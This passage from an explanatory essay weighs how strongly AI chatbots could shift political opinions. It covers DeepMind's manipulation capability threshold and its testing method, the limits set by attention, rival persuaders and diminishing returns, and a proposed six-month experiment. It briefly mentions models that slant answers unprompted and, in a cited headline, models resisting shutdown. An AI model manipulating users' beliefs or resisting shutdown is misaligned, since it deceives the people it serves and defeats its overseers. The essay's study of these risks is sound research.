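Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by adding a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could pose a serious risk without safeguards, for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

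Google DeepMind (2026) calls this level exploratory and explains how it tests for manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to material that doesn't involve AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model without that explicit instruction. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and observe what participants do. The tests cover how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries.

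A test like this could detect a model that slants its answers without being told to, which is close to Altman's worry about accidents. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, so it is less clear what the company would do if nobody had misused the model. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, also criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

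### Attention, rivals and diminishing returns

The argument for strong effects is weakest when it comes to attention. According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Suppose a video moves each viewer by 0.1 points and reaches 50 million people, while a chatbot moves each user by 10 points and reaches 100,000. The video produces five times as much total change, although the chatbot is 100 times as persuasive per person.

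Assistants that people already use could escape this limit. In October 2025 Altman said that about 10% of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and guessed that it might be 30% a year later. But people mostly use assistants for things other than political news and information. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 27% of people trusted generative AI for this purpose, and only 7% used it that way. The survey is old for such a fast-growing technology.

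Competition from other persuaders may also limit the effects of stronger systems. If both sides in a campaign have equally good chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out, as the effects of rival ads seem to. The psychologist Tom Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that people would trust models less if the models became unreliable and started to push lies. Some groups already distrust Wikipedia for what they see as its political bias, and Simon and Altay expect the same to happen with AI.

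This correction should work against crude propaganda but less well against a mild slant, since participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Competition between assistants also protects someone asking about a ballot measure only if she consults more than one, or if somebody else compares their answers and publishes the result.

Persuasive skill also seems to have diminishing returns. In the 2026 experiments, lifting the limits on speed and length tripled the number of claims a model made, to 37, and added about four points. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, where each tripling brings roughly the same gain. Another four points would therefore take more than 100 claims, which few people would read. In the British experiments, training models with much more computing power also added little.

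A future system might persuade in another way, such as by becoming a trusted companion over several years. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set that possibility aside as "entirely speculative". Researchers still haven't measured it, but hundreds of millions of people now talk with chatbots every week. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues note in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that academics and pundits have generally assumed that the effect of one exposure to partisan media fades and that repeated exposures add up. For an assistant people use daily, the balance between fading and accumulation matters more than the size of the first day's effect.

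### What each side predicts

Both sides can accept that a paid conversation about an unfamiliar issue moves opinions by several points, that most of the change fades, and that party loyalty hardly moves. Another study with those results wouldn't help decide between the two sides. The table lists cases where their predictions differ.

| Case | If human resistance is the main limit | If skill and access are the main limits |
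|---|---|---|
| Newer models hold conversations of the same length | Effects level off near today's | Effects keep rising |
| People use one slanted assistant for six months | The effect stays close to that of a single conversation | The effect grows as conversations accumulate |
| Similar people use assistants with different slants | Their opinions stay similar | Each group drifts toward its assistant's position |
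| Only one side of an obscure referendum has a widely used chatbot | The result hardly changes | That side gains noticeably |
| Rival campaigns have equally good systems | Effects mostly cancel out | The company that supplies both can still tilt the outcome |

Researchers could test the second and third cases together by randomly assigning people to assistants that lean different ways on a few obscure policy questions. Participants would use the assistants for everyday tasks for six months, and researchers would survey them again some months later. With 5,000 people for each slant, and opinions that have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 1.2 points. That is enough to distinguish a gap of two points, about the effect that remained from a single conversation in 2026, from a gap of six. Participants would have to agree in advance to use an assistant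 that might be biased, which could make them more guarded than ordinary users. But unlike the feed experiments on Facebook, this one wouldn't need a platform's cooperation, since researchers can write the instructions for a commercial model themselves.
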